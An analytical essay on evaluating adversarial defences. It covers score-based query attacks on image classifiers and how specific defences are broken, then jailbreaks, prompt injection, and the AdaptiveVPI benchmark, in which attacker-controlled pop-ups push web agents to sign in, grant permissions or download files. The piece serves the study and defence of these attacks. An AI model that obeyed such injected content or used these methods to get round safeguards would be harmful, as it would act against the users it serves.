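A paper can legitimately claim that its defence will usually stop an attacker limited to a given number of queries. Athalye and colleagues rejected limits on an attacker's computing power, but a query limit is easier to justify because the service can count queries and refuse any beyond the limit. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* states a limit on the perturbation's norm and a query budget $Q$. An attack that uses the model's weights does not refute such a claim, even if its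 output lies inside the perturbation set.

The claim still needs adaptive tests within those limits. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke an earlier defence called AAA this way. The attacks it targets make small changes to an image and keep those that reduce the margin $L$ between the top class and the runner-up. The first version of AAA divided the margin's range into intervals of length $\tau$ and reversed the direction within each:

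$$D(L) = 2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L .$$

With $\tau = 1$, a fall in the true margin from 2.6 to 2.3 appears as a rise from 2.4 to 2.7, so the attacker discards a useful change. But an attacker who knows about the reversal can keep the changes that raise the observed margin. The AAA paper therefore replaces this version with a sine-shaped function that has both rising and falling stretches.

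Fu and colleagues got around the new version by alternating directions. Their attack searches for inputs that lower the observed margin until it stops making progress, then for inputs that raise it, and keeps switching between the two. Accuracy on ImageNet was 61.7% under the ordinary attack and 41.5% under the alternating one. The new attack was adaptive in the strict sense because it still used only scores and searched the same ball.

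Their own defence breaks each interval into narrow strips and alternates between two formulas. If $b$ is the bottom of the interval and $r = L - b$, the observed margin is

$$b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \quad\text{or}\quad b + h\tau - h\,r ,$$

where $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For $\tau = 8$ and $h = 0.3$, with ten strips per interval, four successive improvements look like this:

| True margin | Observed margin |
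|---|---|
| 4.4 | 5.48 |
| 3.6 | 1.32 |
| 2.8 | 4.36 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 |

An attacker who has reached 3.6 sees both further improvements as setbacks. Fu and colleagues report that this defence stayed more accurate than earlier ones under the adaptive attacks they tried.

However, an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can undo the formulas. The observed margin never leaves its interval, and only the first formula gives values above $b + h\tau$, so the attacker can tell which formula was used. Here $b + h\tau$ is 2.4, so an observed margin of 5.48 came from a true margin of $(5.48 - 2.4)/0.7 = 4.4$, and an observed margin of 1.32 came from a true margin of $(2.4 - 1.32)/0.3 = 3.6$. The defence therefore depends on keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret, like a cryptographic key. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a secret key, but an adaptive test should check whether an attacker could estimate $\tau$ and $h$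 within the query budget.

The gradient-confusion defence has a different design. If $f$ is the true margin and $\tilde f$ is the margin an attacker sees, it looks for probabilities that solve

$$\min\; \langle \nabla_x f(x), \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|M(x) - \tilde M(x)\|_1 \le \xi ,$$

where $M(x)$ and $\tilde M(x)$ are the true and returned probabilities and $\xi$ limits the change. A negative value means that the visible gradient points the attacker the wrong way. The gradient-confusion paper gives a theoretical argument that this makes gradient-estimating attacks take more steps. An attack that takes more steps may still succeed, so the protection depends on the size of $Q$. The paper also reports that the defence was effective against several adaptive attacks.

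Anyone who sees the scores also sees the predicted class, so they can switch to a decision-based attack, which ignores the scores. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence neither helps nor harms against such attacks. Altering the scores therefore can't force an attacker to use more queries than the best attack that ignores them needs. Decision-based attacks often need more queries, so the defence may still be worthwhile, but a claim about $Q$ queries should be tested against these attacks too.

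### Whether norm balls matter

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that small norm balls have little to do with security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so it has no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

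Norms are also poor measures of how similar images look to people, since images at the same $L_2$ distance from an original can look very different from each other. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and Gilmer and colleagues also question whether a stop-sign classifier is better if it resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

The reply is that if a paper reports 50% accuracy within a ball and a better search of the same ball lowers that to 0%, the paper's conclusion was wrong whether or not real attackers stay within the ball. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, add that robustness within a ball was a meaningful necessary condition for robustness, though not a sufficient one, and that it let researchers compare methods.

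Robustness within the ball is necessary for robustness against a real attacker only if the attacker's perturbation set contains the ball. This holds for someone who can edit a digital photograph in any way that preserves its content, since they can also make tiny changes. It may not hold for malware, where a small change to a detector's input features might not correspond to any working program. It also doesn't hold for someone who can only put stickers on a sign, because they can't adjust every pixel that the camera records. In these cases, a model could fail within the ball and still resist every attack that someone could carry out.

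The objection is stronger than the reply for deciding what to deploy. The ImageNet-UA results support the objection, since two models that differed by 58 percentage points on the $L_\infty$ ball differed by only about three on other distortions. The reply is enough if the aim is to judge whether a published claim is true.

Norm balls also make mistakes easy to catch. An evaluator can subtract the original image from the perturbed one to see whether an attack exceeded its limit. Checking whether an image's content has survived usually takes human judges, who may disagree. A realistic set is worth testing as well, but it makes false claims harder to detect.

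### Language models and web agents

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. For image classifiers, researchers limit the perturbation because turning a cat into a dog changes the correct answer. Rando and colleagues point out that harmful output counts as a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text. If $P$ is the set of all prompts and $b$ is a forbidden behaviour drawn from a test list, the counterpart of robust accuracy is

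$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\min_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}\{M(p) \text{ does not produce } b\}\Big].$$

The set $P$ contains every prompt that anyone could write and, unlike $S(x)$, does not depend on an original input. A new style of jailbreak is therefore already in $P$, even if the developers didn't anticipate it. If a defence trained on known jailbreaks fails against the new style, training searched $P$ poorly, just as adversarial training fails when its attack misses much of a norm ball.

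Rando and colleagues note that, with such a broad set, a request to repeat a harmful passage would count as a successful attack, although it reveals no meaningful weakness. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder than checking a class label. Evaluators often use another language model to judge the output, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. For images, accuracy under attack can never be lower than robust accuracy, but this guarantee depends on scoring each answer correctly. Measured robustness can fall below the true value if the judge counts harmless answers as failures, or rise further above it if the judge misses harmful ones.

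Failure to find an attack is weak evidence of robustness here too. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually along a gradient, and Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Passing a test with a fixed list of attacks is even weaker evidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) defeated 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) by adapting its attacks to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that defences that look robust to fixed attacks can fail against adaptive ones.

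In some studies, attackers can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it, as well as write prompts. This access would make attacking an image classifier trivial, because the attacker could train it to be wrong, but it is worth studying in language models because the attacker may want dangerous information that the model already holds. For a defence claimed only to resist prompts, an attack that changes the weights is the closest counterpart of an unforeseen attack.

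Rando and colleagues also consider the view that unbounded attacks are a sign of progress, because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that demonstrating a clear and immediate danger is valuable even without a formal definition of harm. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems. One could, for instance, limit the attacker to a fixed-length prefix or to small edits of a sentence.

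AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark for web agents (language models that browse websites for a user), sets explicit limits on a realistic attack. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page the agent visits.

| | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent sign in, grant permission or download a file for the attacker | Redirecting the agent without completing the action, which the benchmark scores separately |
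| Knowledge | How the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules | The defence's weights and gradients |
| Content | The wording and appearance of the pop-up and of pages the attacker controls | The user's task, the agent, the defence and pixel-level perturbations |
| Queries | Up to ten rounds with the defended agent | Reusing what one search learned on another page or defence |

Adaptive attacks within these limits succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots. For agents that also read a page's interactive elements, the average was 91.99% across eleven set-ups.

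These figures don't separate the effect of weak search from that of an unexpected perturbation set. The benchmark's developers chose the set, and the benchmark's pages conceal the attacker's aim, which earlier benchmarks stated openly on the screen. Even an unadapted page may be a new kind of input for a defence built to detect openly malicious instructions. The benchmark includes an attacker who doesn't know the defence and uses fixed pages. That attacker's success rate shows how well the defences cope with the new pages, and any increase under the adaptive attacker shows the effect of adaptation.

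The terms "adaptive attack" and "unforeseen attack" have usable meanings for language models when the threat model specifies the access, content and queries allowed to an attacker. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the finished defence but stays within those limits. An unforeseen attack uses a power or route that the defence's developers left out, such as a compromised browser when they assumed only malicious web pages. If the developers stated no limits, a successful attack still proves that the system can fail, but nobody can tell from it whether they tested the intended attacks badly or planned for too few.
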